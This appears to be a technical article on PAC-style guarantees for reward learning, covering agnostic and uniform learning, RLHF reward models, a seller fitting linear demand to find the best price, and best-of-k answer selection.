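# Acting near-optimally when the reward is only partly specified: agnostic and uniform PAC guarantees for reward learning

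## What agnostic and uniform guarantees promise a reward learner

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with objectives nobody has written down in full. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps people around the house. The designer cannot supply a formula that scores everything the robot might do there, but can collect evidence about good work, such as ratings, comparisons or a few firm requirements, and have a program infer a score from it. The program then acts on that score, and the designer wants some assurance that its actions will be good.

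Statistical learning theory gives bounds on a learner's error that hold with high probability for a given number of samples. The theory was developed around prediction, and its theorems do not automatically apply to a reward learner, which has to choose actions.

### Rewards, policies and regret

A reward function is a rule that scores how good an action is in a given situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response a, and the true reward is a number r(x, a) that the learner never sees in full. A policy π is a rule for acting: for each prompt it assigns a probability to each response. The value of a policy is the reward it earns on average,

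V(π) = E[r(x, a)],

where x comes from the distribution of prompts and a comes from the policy. Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy chosen, both measured by the true reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use these definitions for a learner that works from a fixed set of past data. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a regret of 0.05 means that the policy gives up five hundredths of a point per prompt.

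Much of the theory deals with one prompt and one response at a time, a setting called a contextual bandit. In longer tasks, where an action also affects the next situation, the value is the expected sum of rewards over all steps.

The learner searches a reward class, the set of reward functions it considers. The class might be every linear function of some chosen features, or every function that a given neural network architecture can compute. The problem is realizable if the class contains the true reward.

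### How RLHF learns a reward and then uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward learning, because developers train language models with it. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well on that reward model.

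Fitting a reward to comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The developer picks the reward function in the class that makes the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, the developer cannot learn the overall level of reward from comparisons, because the formula uses only differences. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted comparison.

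The second stage maximizes the learned reward f minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before reward training:

E[f(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximizing policy multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by e^(f(x, a)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large τ keeps the policy near its starting point, π₀. As τ shrinks, the policy approaches the greedy one, which always gives the response with the highest learned reward.

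Kaufmann and colleagues mention that splitting the work this way lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it in isolation. That evaluation, however, measures only how well the model predicts.

### The PAC guarantee, with and without a true member

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting whether a human rater will accept a response, and wants one whose error rate on fresh responses is at most ε = 0.1. A random sample can be unrepresentative, so the developer tolerates a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

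Take the realizable case first, in which one of the 1,000 rules never errs. The developer keeps any rule that fits the whole sample. A bad rule, with an error rate above ε, gets through m independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Adding up this probability over all the rules in the class H gives at most |H|e^(−εm), and setting that equal to δ gives the sample size that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive for finite classes:

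m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With the numbers above, that is about 100 samples.

An agnostic guarantee does not assume that any rule is perfect. Raters disagree with one another, and even the best of the 1,000 rules might err 30% of the time. No learner could then promise an error of 0.1. A learner can instead promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of its chosen rule is at most the error of the best rule in the class plus ε. If ε is 0.1, a rule with a 40% error rate satisfies this guarantee.

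Elimination no longer works, because every rule makes mistakes on the sample. The learner has to compare error rates instead. It can do so because of uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the error rates measured on the sample are close to the true error rates for all rules in the class simultaneously. Suppose each measured rate is within ε/2 of the true one. Then the rule with the lowest measured error has a true error at most ε/2 above its measured error. That measured error is no higher than the best rule's measured error, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The chosen rule's true error is therefore at most ε above the best rule's.

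It matters that the closeness holds for every rule. The learner picks the rule that looks best on this sample, and if even one bad rule could look excellent by luck, the learner might well pick it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, limits that luck for a single rule, and adding up over the class gives

m = (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ),

or about 2,100 samples in the example. Most of the difference comes from ε being squared. Catching a rule that errs one time in ten, when a perfect rule is in the running, takes a few dozen examples. Telling a 30% error rate from a 35% one takes far more.

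| Rules in the class | ε | Samples, realizable | Samples, agnostic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 169 | 3,501 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |

All rows use δ = 0.05. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so having a thousand times more rules requires little extra data. For infinite classes of yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

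For prediction, losing realizability increases the number of samples needed but rarely makes learning impossible. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a short general argument for this. The procedure starts with a batch of unlabelled examples and any learner that works in the realizable case. It runs the learner once on every labelling of the batch that some rule in the class could have produced, which gives a finite list of candidates. With high probability one of them is close to the best rule in the class, and a fresh labelled sample is enough to find a good one. Trying so many labellings can make the procedure hopelessly slow, but its guarantee about how much data is needed holds in many settings. A wrong class often does more harm in reward learning, because the goal is different.

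### Incomplete knowledge and wrong knowledge

"Partly specified" can mean two things that call for different remedies. A reward is underspecified when everything the learner knows about it is true but several reward functions, called the consistent set, fit that knowledge. A problem is misspecified when the true reward, or the way people actually give feedback, violates the learner's assumptions.

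Suppose an assistant buys train tickets for a client and knows that the client cares about either speed or price, but not which. This is underspecification, and one well-chosen question would resolve it. Now suppose the assistant considers only speed and price, but the client uses a wheelchair and needs step-free access. More purchase records will make the assistant surer of how the client trades speed against price, but no estimate of that tradeoff can represent the need for step-free access. Approximation error is the error that remains in the best member of a class, even with unlimited data. In the decomposition that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use, it also includes noise, such as two raters judging the same response differently.

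Realizability does not solve underspecification. The same textbook proves a "no free lunch" theorem about a learner that assumes nothing. If a sample is less than half the size of a set of points and its labels are noise-free, then for any learning algorithm there is a labelling of the set on which, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm has an error rate of at least 1/8. The proof pairs labellings that agree everywhere except at one point missing from the sample. Both labellings in a pair fit the data perfectly, and whatever the algorithm predicts at that point is wrong for one of them. The class of all labellings contains the true one, so the failure is not due to approximation error.

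### Near-optimal compared with what?

The ticket example also shows why "near-optimal" needs a benchmark. Say the rewards are these:

| Ticket | Reward if the client wants speed | Reward if the client wants a low price | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Express train | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overnight coach | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regional train | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose the client actually wants speed. A regional ticket then falls 0.3 short of the express, the true optimum. Now suppose the assistant can buy only from an agency that sells regional and coach tickets. The regional ticket is the best in that smaller class, so it has no shortfall and the purchase is a complete success under an agnostic guarantee. How well it serves the client depends on how good the agency's tickets are, which the guarantee does not address.

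The remaining benchmark is the worst case over the consistent set. An assistant that can buy any ticket but cannot find out what the client wants risks losing a full point with the express or the coach, but at most 0.3 with the regional train. The regional train therefore minimizes the largest possible regret (minimax regret), though it is optimal under neither reward. More data of the same kind would not improve on this choice.

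### Two meanings of "uniform"

In uniform convergence, and in most of learning theory, "uniform" means that a single sample size m, fixed in advance, works for every rule in the class and every distribution the data might come from. Without this, the guarantee would have little practical use, because the learner would need to know the distribution to know how much data to collect.

A reward learner facing a consistent set may instead want a single output that is good for every target still consistent with the data. Ordinary PAC learning doesn't guarantee this. It requires that for every target, with probability 1 − δ, the output is good for that target. The stronger guarantee is that with probability 1 − δ, the output is good for every target that fits the data. Under the ordinary guarantee, the samples on which the learner fails may differ from target to target. With 1,000 possible targets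 and a 5% failure rate for each, nearly every sample could cause the learner to fail for at least one target.

The gap is as wide as it can be in an example by Benedek and Itai, which Hopkins and colleagues retell for another purpose. Points are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the target labels either every point 1 or only a finite set of points 1 and the rest 0. The learner needs only one labelled point, and guesses that all points share its label. A finite set has probability zero, so for any fixed target this guess has zero error with probability one. But a sample whose labels are all 1 fits both the target that labels every point 1 and the target that labels only the sampled points 1. These two targets disagree almost everywhere, so no single output can be close to every target that fits the sample, even though the learner almost never fails on the target it actually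 faces.

*Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) introduced the stronger demand as "probably uniformly approximately correct" (PUAC) learning, for a distribution fixed in advance, and showed that uniform convergence suffices for it. The Benedek–Itai class lacks uniform convergence, so this result does not apply to it. Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, who originated the notion, later proved that PAC and PUAC learnability coincide for binary classification, according to Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*.

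Hanneke and colleagues' own result concerns a harsher setting, the model in Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which differs from the PAC model usually credited to that paper. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, though it can query whether any point is positive. Its output must contain no false positives but may miss a small share of the true positives. Hanneke and colleagues prove that any class learnable in this model is also learnable with the uniform guarantee over all surviving targets. They obtain this guarantee by running the original learner with the stricter failure probability δ/|H| in place of δ.

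The proof starts with a rival target that agrees with every example and answer so far. If the rival had been the truth, the learner could have seen the same record and would have produced the same output. So the chance that the rival survives and the output is bad for it is at most the learner's ordinary failure probability, δ/|H|. Summing over all |H| rivals gives a bound of δ. The paper also shows that the amount of data needs to grow only with ln(1/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, replacing δ with δ/|H| raises that logarithm from about 3 to about 10, so the stronger guarantee needs roughly three times as much data.

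That requires little, but it applies only to classes that are learnable in Valiant's model, and the ban on false positives excludes some very simple ones. One is the class of targets on an infinite set of points that mark either every point positive or all but one. Its VC dimension is 1, and a PAC learner, which also sees negative examples, can learn it by calling every point positive except one that the sample has shown to be negative. An exception common enough to matter would almost certainly appear in a large sample. Hanneke and colleagues show that no learner succeeds in Valiant's model, because any point the learner hasn't checked could be the exception, and it cannot check them all. A reward learner that must never take an action that some consistent reward forbids is in much the same position.

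### From predicting to choosing

All the guarantees so far concern labels or scores. To see what can go wrong when a learner acts on them, take one prompt with three possible responses and two candidate reward models.

| Response | Share of the training data | True reward | Model f | Model g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

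Model f is exactly right on 99.9% of the data, and its mean squared error is 0.001. The error of model g is about 0.17, some 170 times larger. If the reward class consists of f and g, an agnostic learner with plenty of data will return f, which fully satisfies the agnostic guarantee. But a greedy policy based on f always gives response C and has a regret of 0.8, the worst possible, whereas a greedy policy based on g gives response A and has no regret.

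The penalty in RLHF reduces this harm. With τ = 0.1, training on f raises the share of C from 0.1% to only about 1.4%. With τ = 0.02, it rises to about 98%. The harm therefore depends on how strongly the policy optimizes the learned reward, which the reward model's prediction error does not measure. Harm can also occur without an error on a rare response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that the feedback happened to favour. It gives a two-response example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training.

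A reward model can also have large errors that don't affect its choices. If a correct model's scores for some prompt all rise by 10, its squared error there becomes 100, but it still picks the same response. Lee and colleagues therefore first subtract from each score the average for its prompt, which leaves only the differences between responses. They show that small error on these centered scores implies small regret when the data cover the responses that matter to the decision. The earlier example badly violates that condition, because a policy that always gives C makes C 1,000 times more likely than it was in the data.

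One could also skip the reward model and learn to make good decisions directly. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) studies how to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best policy in a given class, whether or not that class contains an optimal one. In a one-step problem, a learner can do this by trying actions at random and recording the rewards, but the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of actions. This is practical for ten actions but not for all the paragraphs a language model could write, so developers still fit reward functions and trust them on responses that nobody has rated. This raises the question of when a guarantee on the reward predictions also guarantees a good decision.

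## A seller who knows only the general shape of demand

If a shop with no competitors knew how many customers would buy at each price, it could find the price that brings in the most revenue. In practice it knows only a few general facts about its customers and how much it sells at the prices it charges. *Learning Underspecified Models* (Cho and Libgober, 2022) proves that such a seller can still find the best price by fitting straight lines to its sales, even if the true demand curve is not straight. The seller's model ends up wrong at almost every price but right at the best one, whereas model f was accurate almost everywhere except where it mattered for the decision.

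### What the seller knows

Each buyer has a valuation, the most they would pay, and buys one unit if the price is no higher than that. Let F(p) be the share of buyers with valuations below p. Expected demand is then 1 − F(p), and with no production costs the reward for charging p is the revenue

r(p) = p(1 − F(p)).

The seller does not know F and has no prior probabilities over the possibilities. It knows only two properties of F, which infinitely many demand curves share.

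The main one is an increasing hazard rate. The hazard rate is f(p)/(1 − F(p)), where f is the density of valuations. It measures what share of the remaining buyers a small price rise would drive away, and the seller knows that this share grows as the price goes up. Revenue is at its peak where its slope, 1 − F(p) − p f(p), is zero, or equivalently where

(1 − F(p))/f(p) = p.

The left side is the inverse of the hazard rate, so it falls as p increases, while the right side rises. They can cross only once, so there is a single best price and no other price at which revenue has zero slope.

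The seller also knows that the density is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of price. This rules out sudden bends in the demand curve, so a line fitted over a narrow range of prices approximates the curve well there, and the same error bound holds for every allowed curve.

The seller's problem is therefore underspecified, and the line it fits is misspecified because the true curve is usually not a line. Cho and Libgober think it matters whether such a seller is described as believing that demand is a line, which would be a mistake, or that the best price and quantity are the same as those of some line, which is correct for every demand curve. If the best price is p* and the quantity sold there is q*, the line with intercept 2q* and slope −q*/p* has the same optimum. Their seller could estimate the whole curve but chooses the line because it takes less computation.

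### What the algorithm has to achieve

An algorithm "uniformly learns" the set of demand curves if, for every ε and δ, there is a number of rounds T after which it forecasts the true best price, and the quantity sold at that price, to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As usual in learning theory, "uniformly" means that the same T has to work for every curve in the set. T may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and logarithmically in 1/δ.

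Cho and Libgober changed the framing between versions of their paper. The October 2022 draft centers on uniform learnability. The December revision recasts the problem as a game in which nature picks the demand curve and the seller picks an algorithm. The seller looks for a dominant algorithm, which does at least as well as any other whichever curve nature picks. In the published version, Cho and Libgober (2025), the seller looks for an ε-dominant algorithm, which comes within ε of the best response to every curve, for any small ε. An algorithm that uniformly learns the set already has this property. The seller estimates two parameters in all three versions.

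In most games, the best move depends on what the opponent does. A dominant algorithm exists here because the December revision scores the seller by its average error over an infinite future, so mistakes made during any finite learning period don't affect the score. If the seller discounts the future, Cho and Libgober can guarantee only ε-dominance, and only for a sufficiently patient seller.

### The algorithm

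The seller starts with some line q = β₀ + β₁p, where β₁ is negative, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the price that would maximize revenue if the line were true, which is b = −β₀/(2β₁).
2. Charge b + x, where x is a small random experiment with mean zero and variance σ².
3. Observe the quantity sold and subtract the line's forecast at that price. Call the difference e.
4. Update the line by a small step of size a.

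The update comes from least squares and works out as

β₁ ← β₁ + a·e·x/σ²,

β₀ ← β₀ + a·e·(1 − b·x/σ²).

Suppose the seller tries a price slightly above b and sells less than the line predicted. Then x is positive, e is negative, and the slope becomes steeper. If nothing sells, the seller lowers the intercept, which lowers the next price. If everybody buys, the seller raises the intercept. The seller resets the estimates if they leave the range that any allowed demand curve could justify.

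The seller handles only four numbers per round: two coefficients, a price and a quantity. Ordinary recursive least squares needs six, because it also tracks the mean and variance of past prices. The seller already knows these because it designed the experiments.

### Why the wrong line finds the right price

Ignore the noise for a moment and suppose that the seller refits its line completely at the current price b. With small experiments on either side of b, the fitted line is almost the tangent to the demand curve there. It passes through the true quantity 1 − F(b) and has the true slope −f(b). The price that maximizes revenue on this line is

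b′ = (1 − F(b) + b f(b)) / (2f(b)).

The seller stops moving when b′ = b, which gives 1 − F(b) = b f(b), the condition for the true revenue curve to be flat at b. Whether revenue is rising or falling at a price depends only on the quantity sold there and the slope of demand. The tangent line matches both, so its errors at distant prices don't affect this condition.

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, had already found this mechanism in a closely related pricing problem. They rewrite the refit as

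b′ = b + r′(b)/(2f(b)),

where r′(b) is the slope of the true revenue curve. If revenue would rise with a higher price, the refit raises the price, and otherwise it lowers it. A seller who thinks it is estimating a line is in effect climbing the true revenue curve.

Take the demand curve 1 − p² for prices between 0 and 1. Its hazard rate, 2p/(1 − p²), is increasing. Revenue is p − p³, which peaks at p = 0.577 with a value of 0.385. The tangent at b is q = 1 + b² − 2bp, so the next price is (1 + b²)/(4b). Starting from 0.8, the seller gets this sequence:

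| Price charged | Line fitted there | True revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.800 | 1.640 − 1.600p | 0.288 |
| 0.513 | 1.263 − 1.025p | 0.378 |
| 0.616 | 1.379 − 1.232p | 0.382 |
| 0.560 | 1.313 − 1.120p | 0.384 |
| 0.587 | 1.344 − 1.173p | 0.385 |

After one refit, revenue is within 2% of the maximum. The price overshoots each time, but the error roughly halves with each refit. The fitted lines approach 1.333 − 1.155p, which describes demand very poorly at low prices, since it predicts that 133% of customers would take the product if it were free.

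### Small steps and a common speed

Complete refits do not always converge. For the demand curve 1 − p⁴, which also has an increasing hazard rate, the best price is 0.669. A seller who starts at 0.680 and refits completely moves to 0.653, then 0.695, then 0.634, in ever wider swings. Each move is in the right direction but too large. A seller who moves only a fifth of the way to each recommended price goes from 0.680 to 0.675 to 0.672 and converges.

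Besbes and Zeevi, who analyse complete refits, therefore need an extra condition that limits how sharply the demand curve bends. In the notation above, half of (1 − F)·|f′|/f² must be below 1 at every price. Exponential demand curves always satisfy this condition. The curve 1 − p² satisfies it only above a price of about 0.447, and a complete refit at 0.2 would set the next price at 1.3, where nobody buys. Cho and Libgober don't need the condition because they take small steps.

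When the steps are small, the noise averages out and the price moves almost smoothly. Let τ be the number of rounds multiplied by the step size a. The average motion of the price is then

db/dτ = (f(b)/(2|β₁|)) · [(1 − F(b))/f(b) − b].

The bracket is zero at the best price p*, where the inverse hazard rate equals p*. Above p*, the inverse hazard rate is lower, so the bracket is at most p* − b. This pulls the price down at least in proportion to its distance from p*. Below p*, the same argument gives an upward pull. If the factor in front of the bracket is never less than some c, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cτ).

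A single revenue peak is enough for convergence, but the speed may depend on the curve, in which case the seller would not know how long to wait. An increasing hazard rate bounds the bracket in the same way for every curve, and a common c then gives a common waiting time, which makes the guarantee uniform. For example, with c = 0.5 and a step size of 0.0001, shrinking the distance from 0.3 to 0.01 takes about 68,000 rounds. A common c follows immediately if the density has a positive lower bound, but Cho and Libgober need an extra argument for curves on which the density can approach zero.

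They also have to show that random fluctuations rarely push the price far from this average path. Today's price depends on yesterday's sales, so the samples aren't independent, and they use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each new error averages zero given the past.

With a constant step size, the estimate keeps fluctuating, so the seller has to choose the step size to suit the ε and δ it wants. Cho and Libgober obtain a guarantee for every round after T by shrinking the step size like 1/t^ω, with ω between 0 and 1. The small drawback is that the waiting time then grows as a power of ln(1/δ) greater than 1.

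### A better fit can give a worse price

Now suppose the seller has only old sales records, with prices spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and fits one line to them. For demand 1 − p², the best fit is 1.027 − 0.4p. Its root-mean-square error over that range is 0.012, so its predictions would look accurate to anyone who checked them against the records. But the line recommends a price of 1.28 and forecasts revenue of 0.66, when in fact nothing sells at that price.

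Over the same range, the line that gives the right price has an error of 0.179, fifteen times larger than the fitted line's. By any test of prediction on these records, the seller should prefer the fitted line, even though the price it gives earns nothing. This happens because demand is nearly flat at low prices, and the fitted line extends that flatness to higher prices, where demand falls quickly.

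A single fit can also work if the data cover the whole price range. A line fitted to prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 recommends 0.583, which is almost exactly right. The problem with the old records is that they contain no prices near the optimum. A seller who keeps experimenting at the current price collects data where they are about to act, and changes the price if the line doesn't fit those data.

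Even then, keeping all the old data can hurt. Besbes and Zeevi simulate a demand curve of e^(−0.5p), for which the best price is 2. When the seller starts at 4.5 and fits each line to only the latest data, its prices after 10,000 periods cluster around 2. When it fits each line to all the data, they cluster around 2.75, which loses about 5% of revenue. Using all the data makes the estimates less noisy, but the early high prices still tilt the line. If demand were linear, the old data would be harmless, because every part of the curve would imply the same line.

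### Why two parameters

Cho and Libgober prove that no algorithm with fewer than two parameters can reliably forecast both the best price and the quantity sold at that price. In their simplest case, the forecast has one parameter, a valuation that all buyers share. This forecast implies that every customer buys at the best price, but in the example only two-thirds do. More generally, the possible pairs of best price and quantity fill a two-dimensional region, and a reasonably smooth function of one parameter can trace only a curve through it.

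The bound assumes that the seller must forecast the quantity as well as the price. A seller who cares only about the price could store just the price. Besbes and Zeevi compare their method with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz algorithm of 1952, which has no demand model. It measures revenue at two nearby prices and moves towards the one that earns more. The two parameters are therefore the minimum for describing the optimum, which requires more than setting the optimal price.

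Restricting a line to one parameter, however, can substantially reduce revenue. Suppose the seller knows, correctly, that everybody would take the product for free, so it fixes the intercept at 1 and estimates only the slope. If demand is 1 − p², a seller charging p will next charge 1/(2p). Starting at 0.8, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.625 forever, losing about 13% of the maximum revenue on average. The only price it would keep charging is 0.707, which is also not optimal. Besbes and Zeevi show that such cycles can occur in a stable market, and warn that the seller may conclude that its customers keep changing.

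### How well it works in simulation

The theorems don't give the sizes of the constants, so Cho and Libgober also ran the algorithm. They modeled buyers' valuations with normal distributions with a mean of 10, cut off at the mean, and varied the standard deviation from 11 to 16 in steps of 0.001, which gives about 5,000 distributions. The best price ranges from roughly 10 to 20. They ran the algorithm on each distribution for 300,000 rounds of 100 buyers, with a step size of 0.0001 and price experiments of up to 0.75 in either direction.

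For comparison they used a method that Richard Cole and Tim Roughgarden proposed in 2014, which assumes no particular form for the curve. The seller asks buyers to report their valuations and picks the price that would have earned the most given the distribution of these reports. Buyers have no reason to lie, and the method also has a PAC guarantee, but the seller has to remember practically every report.

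| Method | Mean forecast error | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear algorithm | 0.0081 | 0.0027 |
| Cole and Roughgarden, 2 reports per round | −0.0039 | 0.0102 |
| Cole and Roughgarden, 10 reports per round | 0.0003 | 0.0035 |

The linear algorithm's price is typically off by about 0.05, and the comparison method's by about 0.10 with two reports per round. The linear algorithm is slightly more biased because it fits lines over a range of prices, but this bias shrinks with the size of the experiments.

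Cho and Libgober treat two reports per round as the same amount of data as one price and one quantity. That is fair as a count of numbers processed, but the quantity sums up the decisions of 100 buyers, while the two reports come from only two. The result therefore shows that the linear algorithm needs little memory, not that it needs fewer customers. The distributions are also smooth and differ in only one respect, so they are a small and easy part of what the theorem covers. Running 300,000 rounds is practical for a large website, but would take more than 800 years for a shop that changes its price once a day.

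Besbes and Zeevi measured what share of the maximum revenue a line-fitting seller earned over a shorter run of 1,000 periods, using 500 random demand curves from each of three families. In one typical setting, the seller earned 95% of the maximum for linear curves, 96% for exponential curves and 95% for logit curves (S-shaped curves common in models of consumer choice). With more noise and smaller experiments, the share for logit curves fell to 80%.

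The seller's total revenue loss over T periods grows no faster than √T multiplied by (log T)². Earlier work proved that even a seller who knows demand is linear cannot guarantee slower growth than √T. Using the wrong model therefore multiplies the growth rate by at most a factor of order (log T)².

### What the result needs

The seller has to see the true payoff of the action it takes. Suppose it records orders, but customers later cancel a fraction p of the orders placed at price p. If orders follow 1 − p², the algorithm still settles at 0.577. Revenue after cancellations peaks at a price of 0.390, and charging 0.577 instead earns 19% less. More rounds would only make the seller more certain of the price that maximizes revenue before cancellations.

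The seller also has to keep experimenting. Suppose it always charges 0.8, sells 0.36, and models demand with the line 0.72 − 0.45p. On this line, sales at 0.8 are 0.36 and the revenue-maximizing price is 0.8. Sales match the forecast every day, so the seller never learns that it is losing a quarter of its possible revenue. The same thing could happen at any other price, since some line always passes through the observed quantity and makes that price optimal. Trying 0.75 would reveal the error at once, because the line forecasts sales of 0.383 and the true figure is 0.438.

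Price experiments reduce revenue. In the same example, varying the price by 0.1 in either direction around the optimum shifts the resting price only from 0.577 to 0.574, but it lowers average revenue by about 4.5%. Varying the price by 0.03 lowers revenue by about 0.4%, but makes the slope harder to measure through the noise. Besbes and Zeevi resolve this by shrinking the experiments slowly enough that the seller can still estimate the slope.

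Finally, the seller needs a condition on the shape of demand that gives a single optimum. Suppose that 80% of buyers have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% between 0 and 10. Below a price of 1, demand is 1 − 0.82p, and the best price in that range is 0.61, with revenue of 0.305. But the seller could earn 0.5 by charging 5 and selling only to the second group. The hazard rate drops sharply at a price of 1, where the first group stops buying. A seller that starts below 1 settles at 0.61 and has no evidence of a better price, because a straight line fits demand perfectly in that range. Smoothing the corner in the demand curve would not solve this problem.

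The seller's actions are also unusually easy to learn about, because each is a single number that the seller can vary gradually. Learning by trial and error with a wrong reward class can be much harder when the actions have no such order.

### Sellers who plan for the worst, and sellers who stay wrong

Economists more often handle an unknown demand curve in one of two other ways. One, associated with Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, is to choose the action that does best under the worst model the decision maker considers possible. Suppose that demand is either 1 − p² or 1 − 2p. The second curve is lower at every positive price, so a worst-case seller plans for it and charges 0.25. If demand is actually 1 − p², the seller earns 0.234 instead of the maximum of 0.385. This approach is sensible for a seller who can set the price only once, but one who can adjust it would soon notice that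 94% of customers are buying, rather than the 50% expected under the pessimistic curve.

Cho and Libgober object that most worst-case models do not explain how a decision maker would use such evidence, although they acknowledge later work by Hansen and Sargent that does include learning. Recent research has extended the approach to people who suspect that all their models are wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision maker who treats each model as a simplification and also guards against the errors this may cause. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies how this concern changes as evidence comes in. These approaches are more useful than Cho and Libgober's when experiments are impossible or a single bad outcome would be ruinous, because a long-run guarantee gives no protection in the meantime.

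The other tradition studies people who never give up a wrong model. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), for example, takes the error as given and analyses long-run behaviour for every type of error.

 

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) introduced the central idea in this tradition. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts optimally given a belief, and the belief is the best fit, among those the person is willing to consider, to the data that these actions produce. One of the paper's examples is a monopolist who fits a line to a demand curve that may not be linear. In a special case that Yaw Nyarko studied in 1991, no single price is stable, because what the seller learns at any price gives it a reason to move to another.

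Cho and Libgober's seller also fits a wrong line to data that its own prices produce. It does better because it experiments close to the current price and gives recent sales more weight than old ones, so the best-fitting line always stays close to the local tangent. Esponda and Pouzo's framework allows any pattern of data, including sales at widely separated prices, where the best-fitting line can have the wrong slope at the price the seller charges.

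*Essays on Learning in Economic Theory* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, shows that people can keep using a wrong model even when they have infinite data and could switch to the correct one. A simple wrong model that someone firmly believes can be more persistent than a correct one.

A seller who has found the right price can keep the wrong line without harm until the decision changes. Suppose that each unit in the 1 − p² example now costs 0.3 to make. The line that previously gave exactly the right price now gives 0.727, while the best price is 0.686, so the seller has to start experimenting again.

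## Choosing among candidate answers when the true reward is in the class

A developer who wants a better answer from a language model often has the model write several and picks one, because answers cannot be adjusted gradually like a price. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) work out which reward classes allow a learner to pick well. Picking well can take much less information than learning the reward, just as the seller could find the best price without learning the whole demand curve.

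### The pool of candidates

In this model, an answer is either acceptable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). The learner considers a class R of rules for what is acceptable, and R contains the true rule. A reference policy generates the candidates, and for almost every prompt, it gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ.

The learner trains on m prompts, each with k independent, correctly labeled answers from the reference policy. It must then select one of k fresh answers to a new prompt. A class is learnable if, for every γ, ε and δ, there are finite k and m such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner selects an acceptable answer at least 1 − ε of the time. The same k and m must work for every true rule in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference policy that meets the γ condition. Other theory of this kind of selection, such as *Is Best-of-N the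 Best of Them?* (2025) and Sriraman and Block's *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), starts from a given, imperfect reward model instead.

No method of selection can succeed if every candidate is bad. The chance of that is at most (1 − γ)^k, which is below e^(−γk), so it is at most ε when

k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε).

For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives k = 47. The learner will also sometimes select wrongly, so half of ε in the theorem covers those mistakes. This changes the logarithm to ln(2/ε) and raises k to 53.

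### The alignment dimension

A triple is a prompt and two answers to it. A class R of rules shatters d triples if, for each of the 2^d ways to pick a winning answer from every triple, some rule in R accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension of R is the largest number of triples that R can shatter. Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a class is learnable exactly when this number is finite.

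The alignment dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, which counts single answers instead of triples. If R shatters d triples, it can also label their second answers in every possible way. But the alignment dimension can be much smaller, because it counts only disagreements about which of two answers is better.

Suppose an answer is acceptable when it is no longer than some limit that the learner doesn't know. No such rule accepts the longer of two answers and rejects the shorter one, so the class cannot shatter any triple and its alignment dimension is 0. The shortest answer in the pool is acceptable if any answer is, and the learner can pick it without training data.

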